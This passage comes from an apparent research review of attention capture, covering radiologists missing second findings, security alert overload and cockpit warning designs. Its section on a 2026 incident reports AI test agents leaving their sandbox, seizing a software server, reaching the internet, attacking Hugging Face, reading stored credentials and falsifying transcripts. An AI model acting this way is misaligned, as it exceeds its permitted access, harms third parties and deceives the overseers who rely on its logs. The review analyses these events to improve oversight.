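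This should be feasible, since the shipboard fire experiments also presented two problems at once. The silent defect would need to be one that people usually find when nothing else is wrong. The billing defect, which 75% of people resolved, would work well. The class-times defect would be a poor choice because so few people resolved it (8%) that a distraction could hardly lower the rate.

The experiment would also need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose supervisors miss 61% of silent defects in normal running, as they did in the coding experiment, and 81% while busy with a visible failure. If each person faces one defect, the number needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

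7.84 × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.20² ≈ 77

The figure 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. If the visible failure added only 10 percentage points to the miss rate, each condition would need about 350 people. Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number of people needed, but participants would start to expect defects.

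## Medical images: findings missed after a first finding or an AI mark

Radiology researchers have long run experiments similar to the one missing for AI agents. They can digitally add an obvious abnormality to an X-ray that already shows a faint one, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and see whether radiologists still find the faint one. They also know every abnormality in the image. Radiologists already use software that marks suspicious areas, so researchers can also test whether a mark on one abnormality makes people miss another.

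The obvious abnormality corresponds to the visible fault, and the faint one to the developing failure. Unlike that failure, the faint abnormality does not get worse while the radiologist is looking at the image.

### Satisfaction of search

People are more likely to miss an abnormality in an image after they have found another one in it. In the 1960s, radiologists named this *satisfaction of search*, because they thought that readers felt satisfied after a first finding and stopped looking. Cognitive scientists now call it *subsequent search misses*, a name that does not assume a cause. These misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

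In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each scene came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both, and each participant saw only one of them. Participants knew that a scene could contain up to two faces, and they had an average of 30 seconds per scene.

| Share of faint faces missed | Faint face alone | With an obvious face |
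|---|---|---|
| 60 people without medical training | 41.7% | 51.9% |
| 18 radiologists | 31.5% | 50.0% |

The researchers had calculated that they needed 40 people for a reliable result, so the radiologists' figures are only supporting evidence.

Earlier studies often exaggerated the effect. To study what happens after a first finding, researchers dropped the trials in which people found the faint target first. This removed some of the easiest faint targets from the two-target images but not from the single-target ones. In the forest experiment, dropping those trials would alone have lowered the detection rate for faint faces from 58.3% to 55.4%. The actual rate was 46.2%, so most of the effect remained.

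### Why people miss the second finding

The forest experiment supports the original explanation, that people stop too early. Participants who missed a faint face searched for 16.5 seconds on average when it was alone in its scene, but only 12.8 seconds when they also found an obvious face, not counting the time spent reporting that face. Participants who usually searched longer after a first find tended to show a smaller effect.

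Some of this early stopping may have been sensible, because a faint face was less likely in scenes that had an obvious one. Each participant saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, of which 12 (one in three) also had a faint one, and 24 scenes without an obvious face, of which 12 (one in two) had a faint one. Participants did not know these odds, but anyone who sensed them had a reason to spend more time on scenes where they had found nothing yet.

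Earlier evidence was mixed on whether readers stop searching early after a first finding. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists spent as long on images with an added abnormality as on those without one, but still missed more. Total time can hide a drop in the time spent on the rest of the images, though. Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2012), in *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, added nodules (small lumps) to chest CT scans, which consist of many slices. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

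Stopping early also cannot explain why people miss something they have looked at. Adamo and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler displays, such as a search for one letter among others, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed.

Another explanation is that finding one target biases people toward similar ones. In a simulated baggage check with almost 100 possible targets, people missed the second target less often when it resembled the first. But they still sometimes missed it when the two were identical, so this bias cannot be the only cause of the misses.

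The first finding may also use up attention or working memory. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen after they found it. This explanation is the closest to attention capture, because the first finding keeps occupying people after they detect it.

Seeing one abnormality may also make radiologists more reluctant to report others. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but it did not change how well they could tell abnormal images from normal ones or how long they looked. A reluctant reader reports fewer real abnormalities and also fewer false ones. When the researchers reanalyzed their early studies, they found both the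 same reluctance and a loss of accuracy. They do not know why the pattern has changed.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested whether radiologists experience inattentional blindness. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five sets of lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists (83%) missed it, as did all 25 participants without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

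*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this experiment and 13 other papers. In a more realistic study from 2021, 50 radiologists searched seven chest scans for nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass, which 33 radiologists (66%) did not report, and swollen lymph nodes, which 15 (30%) missed.

The reviewers doubt that many of these studies measured true inattentional blindness, which requires something completely unexpected. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists are trained to look for problems other than the one they are investigating, so a breast mass surprises them much less than a gorilla does. This distinction could affect the remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient. People who do well on tests of attention tend to be better at dividing it between things they expect, but their scores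 hardly predict whether they will notice something unexpected. Hiring people with good scores might therefore reduce misses of the problems radiologists are trained to look for, but not of completely unexpected ones.

The review also covers surgeons who worked with computer-drawn outlines laid over their view. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees guided a camera through a model of a patient's head that contained a stray screw. Seven of 17 noticed the screw on an ordinary display, compared with one of 15 who had the outlines. In a later study, 73 surgeons and residents watched a video, and the outlines had no such effect. Workload did matter, as only 8% of those who had to count instrument movements noticed a stray swab, compared with 47% of those who just watched.

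### Computer marks before modern AI

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on medical images. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested whether these marks would reduce missed second findings. Sixteen readers examined 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. About half of the X-rays also showed some other abnormality. A simulated CAD system marked every added nodule and nothing else.

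The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a reader would rate an abnormal image as more suspicious than a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect reading would score 1. For the other abnormalities, the score fell from 0.68 without the nodule to 0.65 when the nodule was present and marked.

Even perfect marks did not prevent satisfaction of search, but this result does not show that they made it worse. The size of the effect did not differ significantly from that in the researchers' earlier experiment without marks. Readers also reported more of the nodules when the software marked them (49 compared with 43).

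In a later experiment, reported in *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (2013), Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues had 15 radiologists in training read 51 chest scans. Marks on the nodules made readers much better at finding them, and no worse at finding other abnormalities. But the readers saw the marks in a repeat session, so familiarity with the scans may have helped. The experiment found no satisfaction of search without the marks, possibly because readers were already missing so many nodules.

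In experiments on searching mammograms (breast X-rays), people generally did better with correct AI marks and worse with marks in the wrong place. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, if they searched the image themselves before seeing the marks. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* similarly concludes that overreliance is worst when marks are present from the start.

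### Current AI systems

Recent studies mostly show that AI helps radiologists and other doctors find more abnormalities. In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (2024), 24 physicians found 75.7% of abnormalities on chest X-rays without AI and 85.6% with it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), the rate for 13 readers rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and every reader improved. False alarms fell in both studies.

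AI marks may reduce satisfaction of search. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026) tested a system that looks for cancer that has spread to the liver. On its own, the system found 71% of the tumors. Radiologists had higher detection rates with its marks than without them. The researchers suggest that readers without AI sometimes overlooked further tumors after finding an obvious one, and that the marks partly made up for this, but they did not test this explanation directly.

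Overall detection rates cannot answer the central question, because they combine findings that the AI marked with those it missed. Suppose radiologists find 70 of 100 abnormalities without AI, and that the AI then marks 80 of the 100. If radiologists find 95% of the marked ones but only 40% of the other 20, they find

76 + 8 = 84 abnormalities

The total has gone up by 14. But if they would have found 70% of the unmarked abnormalities without AI, they now miss six that they would have caught. To detect such a loss, researchers have to compare how often people find the same unmarked abnormalities with and without AI, since the abnormalities that an AI misses may be harder for people to find too.

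Poller, Zheng and colleagues tested unmarked findings separately as early as 2002, in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*. They had one reader ignore the marked areas of 120 mammograms and look for abnormalities elsewhere. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities. One reader is too few to generalize from, but the design would suit tests of current AI.

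### Distraction and false reassurance

A mark could lead to a missed finding in two ways. It could draw the reader's eye away from the rest of the image, or the reader could take the absence of a mark elsewhere as a sign that nothing is wrong there. Only the second can happen on an image with no marks.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) gives an invented example in which a first finding and an AI mark could both contribute to a miss. An AI system marks a suspicious lesion in one breast, at the same spot where an earlier ultrasound had reported one. The radiologist confirms it, stops looking and misses signs of cancer in the other breast. The radiologist may have felt that the job was done or assumed that the AI would have marked anything else.

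Some evidence suggests that people find AI reassuring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), many of the people reading the scans assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. Their comments do not show how many aneurysms they missed as a result.

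The absence of a mark is real evidence that an image is normal. Suppose one screening image in 200 shows cancer, and an AI system marks 80% of the cancers and wrongly marks 10% of the normal images. The chance of cancer on an unmarked image is then

(0.005 × 0.2) / (0.005 × 0.2 + 0.995 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. Someone who treated every unmarked image as normal would almost always be right but would miss a fifth of all the cancers.

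To separate false reassurance from distraction, researchers could show people the same cancers without AI, with an AI system that marks nothing, and with one that marks only something else. If people missed 20%, 30% and 45% of the cancers respectively, false reassurance would account for 10 percentage points and distraction for up to another 15. The 15 points are an upper limit because a mark elsewhere might also make people more confident that the AI would have caught any cancer.

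Marks can also affect how people judge something they have seen. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when there was an incorrect mark. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments but not others.

Reading time is a poor indicator of these effects. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) found that two radiologists took longer with AI than without it. They may have spent the extra time examining what the AI had marked, as the CT readers did with the added nodules.

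### From scans to dashboards

A red status on an agent dashboard is much like a mark on a scan, and a supervisor could make both errors, spending too long on the agent with the alert and taking the other agents' green status as proof that their work is correct. A green status is often weaker evidence than an unmarked scan, because the medical AI has at least checked the image for certain abnormalities.

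Stopping a search early may also do more harm with AI agents than in the forest experiment. There, once one face had been found, another was less likely to be present. When AI agents share a model or instructions, one failure can make others more likely, so a supervisor who relaxes after finding the first error may be relaxing at the wrong time.

The miss rates from these experiments do not apply to people supervising agents. A radiologist has the whole scan available and has learned which abnormalities to look for, while an agent's supervisor may have to open several logs without knowing what kind of error they might contain. The radiologist also only has to report the first finding, not repair it, so the experiments leave out the 20 minutes that a developer might spend on a failing test. That repair time could make attention capture worse for the developer than satisfaction of search is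 for the radiologist, but the experiments cannot tell us by how much.

Written reports are more like an agent's log than images are. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) adapted the gorilla experiment to text. They asked physicians to interpret four radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who*. Researchers could do the same with an agent's log by inserting a line that reveals an error.

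## Security alerts and the AI incidents of 2026

A large organization's computers produce far more log entries than anyone could read, so security software searches them for signs of an attack and raises alerts. Analysts in a *security operations center* handle these alerts and, like someone supervising AI agents, depend on them to know which logs to open. In 2026, some of the intruders they had to find were AI agents.

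### How analysts sort alerts

Suppose a security system alerts an analyst that an employee has logged in from another country. The analyst checks whether the employee is traveling and whether the account has done anything else unusual, then closes the alert or passes it on for a fuller investigation. This sorting is called *triage*. The analyst can miss an intrusion by closing the alert too soon or never opening it.

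*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures that the security company Vectra AI published in 2023. Security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds. They could not deal with 67% of the alerts and considered 83% false. If the other 17% were true, a team that picked alerts at random would leave about 510 of roughly 760 true alerts unexamined each day.

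The real number is probably lower, because analysts try to pick the most serious alerts. A true alert also does not always mean a successful intrusion. Vectra sells software for detecting threats, so it has an interest in showing that existing alerts are a problem. Its figures cannot show how many intrusions teams miss, because nobody knows what was in the unexamined alerts. The figures are also evidence of overload rather than attention capture.

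Analysts learn which kinds of alert usually have a harmless local explanation and start to ignore those alerts. This is sensible until an intruder sets one off. Hospital staff face a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and intensive-care nurses faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. Unlike the air traffic controllers described earlier, hospital staff responded measurably more slowly to true alarms as a result.

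AI can help with triage, but analysts in one working security operations center rarely used language models to reach a final decision. They used them mainly to understand an alert and its context, according to a study that Conklin and colleagues also cite.

### A proposal to measure how busy the operator is

An AI system that sorts alerts usually passes a case to a person when the risk is high or the system is uncertain. Conklin and colleagues argue that the decision should also depend on how busy that person is. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who tracks other vessels and plans weapons use while watching security alerts from nearly a thousand devices. A warning of hidden malware appears in the same list as a warning about disk space. Some alerts have causes that the crew cannot fix at sea, and others come from how the system was installed and never clear.

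The proposed system would estimate the sailor's workload from what the submarine is doing. More than 15 tracked vessels, or three or more maneuvers in an hour, would count as high workload. The system would separately estimate exposure to attack, mainly from whether the submarine is communicating with the outside. It would then decide which alerts to show.

| Workload | Exposure | Example | Treatment of alerts |
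|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Routine communications | Show more of them |
| High | Low | Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | Hold back those of low value |
| High | High | Communicating at periscope depth | Depends on their importance and whether experts on shore can help |

None of this comes from an experiment with the system. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that data from the vessel can predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis. Their thresholds still need testing against recorded data and human performance. The evidence that stress narrows attention and that false alarms cause distrust comes from earlier research in other settings.

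Part of the argument also conflicts with the proposed rules. Conklin and colleagues say the same conditions make the sailor busiest and cut the submarine off from help. But their rules assign a low workload to running deep, where help from shore is hardest to reach, and a high workload to periscope depth, where the submarine can raise an antenna.

More seriously, an attacker might be able to manipulate the workload estimate. Conklin and colleagues recognize this risk and leave non-cyber alerts out of their workload rules, but elsewhere they list "the alert volume itself" as an input. If that covers security alerts, an attacker could set off many of them to make the sailor seem busier. The system would then hold back more alerts, perhaps including one about the attacker's real target.

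### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but many found ways to communicate through a server that supplied them with software. A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes what its staff had noticed.

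| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report does not describe a response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to a test and its agents' message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
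| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the software server late on 4 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, then rebuilt it and blocked the route they had found |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity on internal systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and they found further links between the two incidents |

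OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July. Its staff had recognized it nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alert.

### Whether another problem held OpenAI's attention

Responders investigated the June alert and found out what the agents were doing, but they misjudged how serious it was, so this does not look like attention capture. Suspicious network activity is unsurprising in a hacking test, and the earlier calculation of alarm probabilities implies that an alert that often goes off for expected behavior is weak evidence of danger. That may be why staff let the test continue, but OpenAI does not explain their reasoning or say how many similar alerts they had seen.

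The outage in early July resembles attention capture more closely. The failed server was the visible fault, and the agents' communication was part of the developing failure. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

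On-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the outage alert. Perhaps nobody told the leaders about it, or they heard and thought it unimportant, or they were too occupied with the server to think about it. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which of these happened.

Besides getting the server running, the responders discovered that agents had taken it over, and the company reported the security flaw to the server's developer. The outage gave them a reason to look, and without it they might have discovered even less. This is closer to the earlier idea that a visible failure can make people more careful, although they did not investigate far enough to stop what came next.

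There may have been no alerts during the attack itself. OpenAI's timeline of key events lists none between 5 and 19 July. The company had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had used it mainly for internal coding work rather than research tests. This fits the argument that the most dangerous errors may never raise an alert.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or roughly one every six seconds. About 700 agents joined the attack. A person could not have followed those exchanges, and even the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

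The alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and investigating it led staff to the attack on Hugging Face. The intrusion grew while they investigated. Before responders began stopping the tests, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's report does not explain why responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests, so the delay is not evidence that something else held the reviewers' attention.

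### How far hindsight changes the picture

News reports have been more critical of OpenAI than its own account is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports this as an acknowledgment that the signals should have triggered an earlier response.

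Even at the time, people thought the June alert was worth investigating. It is harder to say what they should have decided, since they didn't know what the agents would do in July. But they did know that agents were moving through the network and using the server in a way nobody had intended. That was a reason to stop the test, even if an attack on another company seemed unlikely. Stopping unnecessarily would only have delayed the test, though they may have faced many such choices.

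The independent investigation covered the agents' behavior, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Its scope did not include how OpenAI handled the incident, so OpenAI's report is the main evidence about what the company's responders saw and decided.

The two reports also seem to conflict on the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two claims may concern different records. If monitors did rely on the falsified transcripts, a reviewer could have read one carefully and still been misled.

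### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company used language models to sort its security data and detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. On 17 July, OpenAI still had not linked the attack to its tests, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

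The date of Hugging Face's first alert is unclear. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would mean detection on Saturday 11 July if the attack ended on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, so the defenders may not have caused all of the decline in activity.

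The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests weekend alerts had been a weakness, but the company does not say that anyone missed one.

An attacker can also keep defenders busy with a noisy attack while carrying out a quieter one. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity when it analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. The events therefore included decoys, or at least activity that looked like them, but this doesn't show that anyone was distracted during the attack. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days because the company used AI agents. Its first attempt failed when safety restrictions on commercial AI models blocked the attack data, so it switched to a model it could run itself.

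### Other intrusions

The Straits Times reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence of OpenAI's agents taking over two user accounts and sending unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, two months before the attack. Other researchers thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, but found no evidence of a breach.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes catching this activity in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers think the activity went further than OpenAI's August report described. The report mentions that an agent used an exposed credential to look for a file, but it doesn't mention any alert at the time. OpenAI may have missed an early opportunity, but the case is not evidence of attention capture.

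In another case, an AI agent's access to a Medicare portal on 18 June became known only in August, at least six weeks later. The delay alone is not evidence that another alert had captured reviewers' attention, because the same delay could have occurred if they had dismissed an alert about the portal or never received one.

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and the breaches dated back to April. Staff could have detected the breaches long before the disclosure, so these dates do not show how long detection took and are not evidence of attention capture either.

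Investigators looking for attention capture in incidents like these would need to know which alerts were open, who had read them and what those people were working on at the time. For OpenAI's July outage, the most useful record would show whether the leaders had seen the June finding about the message board before they restarted the tests.

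## Which countermeasures have worked in tests

Because each account of attention capture implies a different remedy, a test of each remedy should look for a different sign of success.

| If people | A remedy should | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| don't perceive the developing failure | free their attention from the visible fault | They notice more failures |
| notice it but postpone it | give them a reason to switch, or someone else to do it | They turn sooner to failures they know about |
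| misread it | confront them with something their diagnosis cannot explain | They drop wrong diagnoses sooner and keep correct ones |
| lose it among alarms | sort, explain or remove alarms | They recognize more failures when several occur together |

Few tests fit neatly into one row. Most compare two complete designs in a simulator, which makes it hard to tell which feature helped.

### Taking away the screen people are looking at

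If people absorbed in a task neglect alarms, they may neglect an additional one too. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried removing information instead. They asked 23 French defense staff to drive a real robot from a closed room, using the picture from its camera. The task was to find a target and read the messages on its two sides.

While each participant was steering close to the target, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took over and headed back to base. The battery icon turned orange, and a message appeared below it. The guidance mode flashed twice, and the mission status changed to "Back to base". The participants had practiced this event and knew they should let the robot return.

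Twelve people got only these alerts. For the other 11, the interface also removed the camera picture for one second and put an explanation of the robot's behavior in its place for three seconds. The picture then returned with the explanation over it for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

| | Alerts only | Alerts and display removal |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the low battery | 4 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
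| Let the robot return | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |

If removal made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all eight people who missed the battery warning would be in the first group. The robot's behavior surprised those eight, but they said they had noticed none of the changes on the screen, as expected under the first account.

Removing the display made the problem visible but did not ensure that everyone treated it as urgent. The one person in the second group who kept the robot had seen the warning, but thought there was enough power left and carried on for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended.

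The experiment does not show that removing the picture helped, because the explanation also appeared exactly where people were looking, and they had time to read it while the robot was stationary. A third group that saw the explanation without losing the picture would have separated these effects. The method also works only if the system controls whatever is holding people's attention. On Flight 401, that was a lamp lens in the first officer's hand, which no display could have hidden.

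*Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested a milder countermeasure, a translucent orange-red flash that covered an air traffic controller's whole screen for 0.3 seconds without hiding the picture. The 22 controllers were not told about it beforehand. The flash shortened reaction times and improved detection, and the half of the controllers who worked out its purpose detected 91.7% of the events. Explaining the flash in advance might help the rest, although the controllers who understood it may have been more alert to begin with.

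Interruptions can also harm the work people are already doing. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) compared five designs for alerts on large screens. Movement attracted attention better than color, even animated color, and controllers sometimes missed alerts. Two designs were intrusive enough to impair the main task, but a simple animated box attracted attention without doing so. Designers who expect many false alarms have a particular reason to prefer the box.

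### United 173 and crew resource management

People may postpone dealing with a problem even when they have had every warning they need. On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 approaching Portland, Oregon, heard a loud noise as the landing gear came down, and an indicator light failed to confirm that the gear had locked. They circled for about an hour while they checked it and prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

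The gear was the visible fault, and the falling fuel level was the developing failure. Unlike the crew of Flight 401, this crew had talked about the developing failure several times. The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel properly and not responding to what his crew told him about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully understood how serious the situation was or failed to make him understand. The crash is therefore a better example of postponement than Flight 401, but an imperfect one, because a pilot can know how much fuel is left without working out how few minutes it will last.

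The NTSB recommended teaching captains to make use of their crews and teaching crew members to be more assertive. In 1979, NASA held a workshop on the failures of leadership and communication behind several jet accidents of that decade, and United began a training program in 1981. Such programs, which became known as *crew resource management*, teach crews to divide tasks, check each other's work and speak up when something seems wrong. When something malfunctions, SKYbrary suggests that the captain hand control of the aircraft to the first officer and then deal with the fault, so that the pilots don't both become fixated on it.

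*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as their instructors wanted. The review could not establish whether it made flying safer, because accidents are too rare for most airlines to measure a change, and aircraft, warning systems and procedures were all improving over the same years.

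Even clear evidence of fewer accidents would not show that assigning someone to watch the whole system prevents attention capture, because the training covers many other things. A watcher also needs the authority to interrupt, or the means to deal with the second problem alone. On United 173, the flight engineer was keeping track of the fuel, but the captain did not act on what the engineer told him.

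### Priority cues and practice

SKYbrary also recommends tools that show which task is most urgent, and simulator exercises in which a more urgent task comes up during another. It cites no tests of either, but the shipboard fire experiment by Schreuder and Mioch offers some evidence on both.

In that experiment, a separate symbol marked urgent fires as a priority, but people often finished putting out a normal fire first if it was nearly out. The experiment had no version without the symbol for comparison, so the symbol may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. Practice seemed to help more, because people made this choice less often on their second attempt.

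A better cue might show what waiting will cost. The fires had hidden deadlines, and Meij found that people switched more readily when the benefit was obvious. On United 173, "17 minutes of flying time left" might have been harder to put aside than a quantity of fuel. (The number is only an example.)

An eye-tracking system could also limit its cues to problems the person has not looked at. *Please have a Look here* (Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that uses eye tracking to guide air traffic controllers' attention. Such a system would help more with failures people have not seen than with those they have decided to leave for later.

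### Questioning the diagnosis

The usual advice for correcting a wrong diagnosis is to bring in a fresh observer or to stop at set times and ask what else could explain the signs. The evidence for fresh observers comes largely from accidents, and the best-known example, Three Mile Island, is ambiguous. On Air Transat Flight 236, a question from the maintenance center briefly changed the captain's actions but not his diagnosis.

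Teaching people to question their own thinking also did not reduce diagnostic errors in one test. Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, taught medical students to guard against two biases, including the tendency to stop looking after a first diagnosis. Students may lack the knowledge to think of a good alternative, so experienced staff could benefit more.

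More specific questions may be more useful, as they seemed to be in the medical simulator trial of wrong initial diagnoses. A crew can use arithmetic to answer "Does the fuel on board plus the fuel used equal the fuel at departure?", but to answer "What else could it be?" they have to imagine other causes when they already think they know the cause.

The timing of scheduled checks also matters. On Flight 236, the last routine fuel check before the imbalance message came too early to reveal the leak. If checks are 30 minutes apart and a failure can start at any moment, the next check comes an average of 15 minutes after the failure starts, and at worst 30 minutes after. An alert about a visible fault could therefore trigger an extra check of everything else before anyone starts a repair.

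### Warnings that help with the next step

Better alarm systems have stronger experimental support. Singer and Dekker (2000), in *Pilot Performance During Multiple Failures*, compared several airliner warning systems in a simulator. Pilots did better with systems that guided them to the next step and showed which equipment still worked. With these features, pilots don't have to work out the state of the aircraft from a list of faults.

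NASA found a similar benefit when it redesigned the Space Shuttle's cockpit displays. *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009) reports results from crews in a shuttle simulator. In the busiest scenarios, where several unrelated faults occurred close together, crews failed to recognize 30% of malfunctions with the old displays and 10% with the new ones. But they used the new displays several months after the old ones, so practice may explain part of the improvement. NASA never installed the new displays in the shuttles, because of limits on time and money.

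Hayashi and colleagues then tested whether automated diagnosis would help further. Eight pilots, each with about 12 hours of training, dealt with electrical faults during simulated spacecraft launches. Each flew seven launches with a basic warning system, which produced a cascade of messages, and seven with a system that named the likely root cause. Selecting that cause also opened the right checklist. In six of the 14 scenarios, a second problem began 55 to 90 seconds after the first, while the pilot was still working on it.

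The pilots also had to watch for color changes on the flight display, where a quantity such as altitude or velocity changed color about every 20 seconds. The researchers told them to treat this task as equally important. The study measured what pilots missed during a repair, which makes it unusually relevant to attention capture.

| | Basic system | Automated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnose a fault | 43 seconds | 24 seconds |
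| Average time to open the checklist | 20 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Looks at the flight display per minute, one fault | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Looks at the flight display per minute, two faults | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| Color changes missed while working on faults | 30 | 3 |
| Failed launches, one fault | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Failed launches, two faults | 12 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

A launch counted as failed if the pilot did not use all the proper checklists or left the switches in the wrong positions. The automated system reduced the number of failures in launches with two problems but made no difference in launches with a single fault.

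Pilots who finished a repair sooner had less time to miss a color change, but that could hardly explain a tenfold difference. They also looked at the flight display more often per minute while they were working. Their looks were not significantly longer, so they seem to have become more willing to interrupt the repair.

Opening the checklist automatically saved about as much time as the diagnosis did, and it needed far less software. The systems also differed in other ways, including simpler diagrams and shorter checklists, so the table shows the effect of all these differences combined. With only eight pilots, the exact numbers could easily change in a larger study.

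Automated diagnosis can also mislead people, as it misled the students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment. The NASA researchers deliberately made their system diagnose a nonexistent fault in eight of the launches, and only one of those launches ended in failure. Eight launches are too few to show that the pilots were safe from wrong advice. The checklists usually included a step to confirm the diagnosis against the readings, which may have protected the pilots.

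### When decision support makes things worse

A display added to help operators can also hurt their performance. In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), 62 students defended a simulated ship by classifying approaching aircraft and firing at hostile ones. One group had only the radar and its controls. The second also had a timeline showing when each aircraft would reach the ship, and the third had a table listing every change in the aircraft. In half the sessions, questions filled the screen for 24 seconds.

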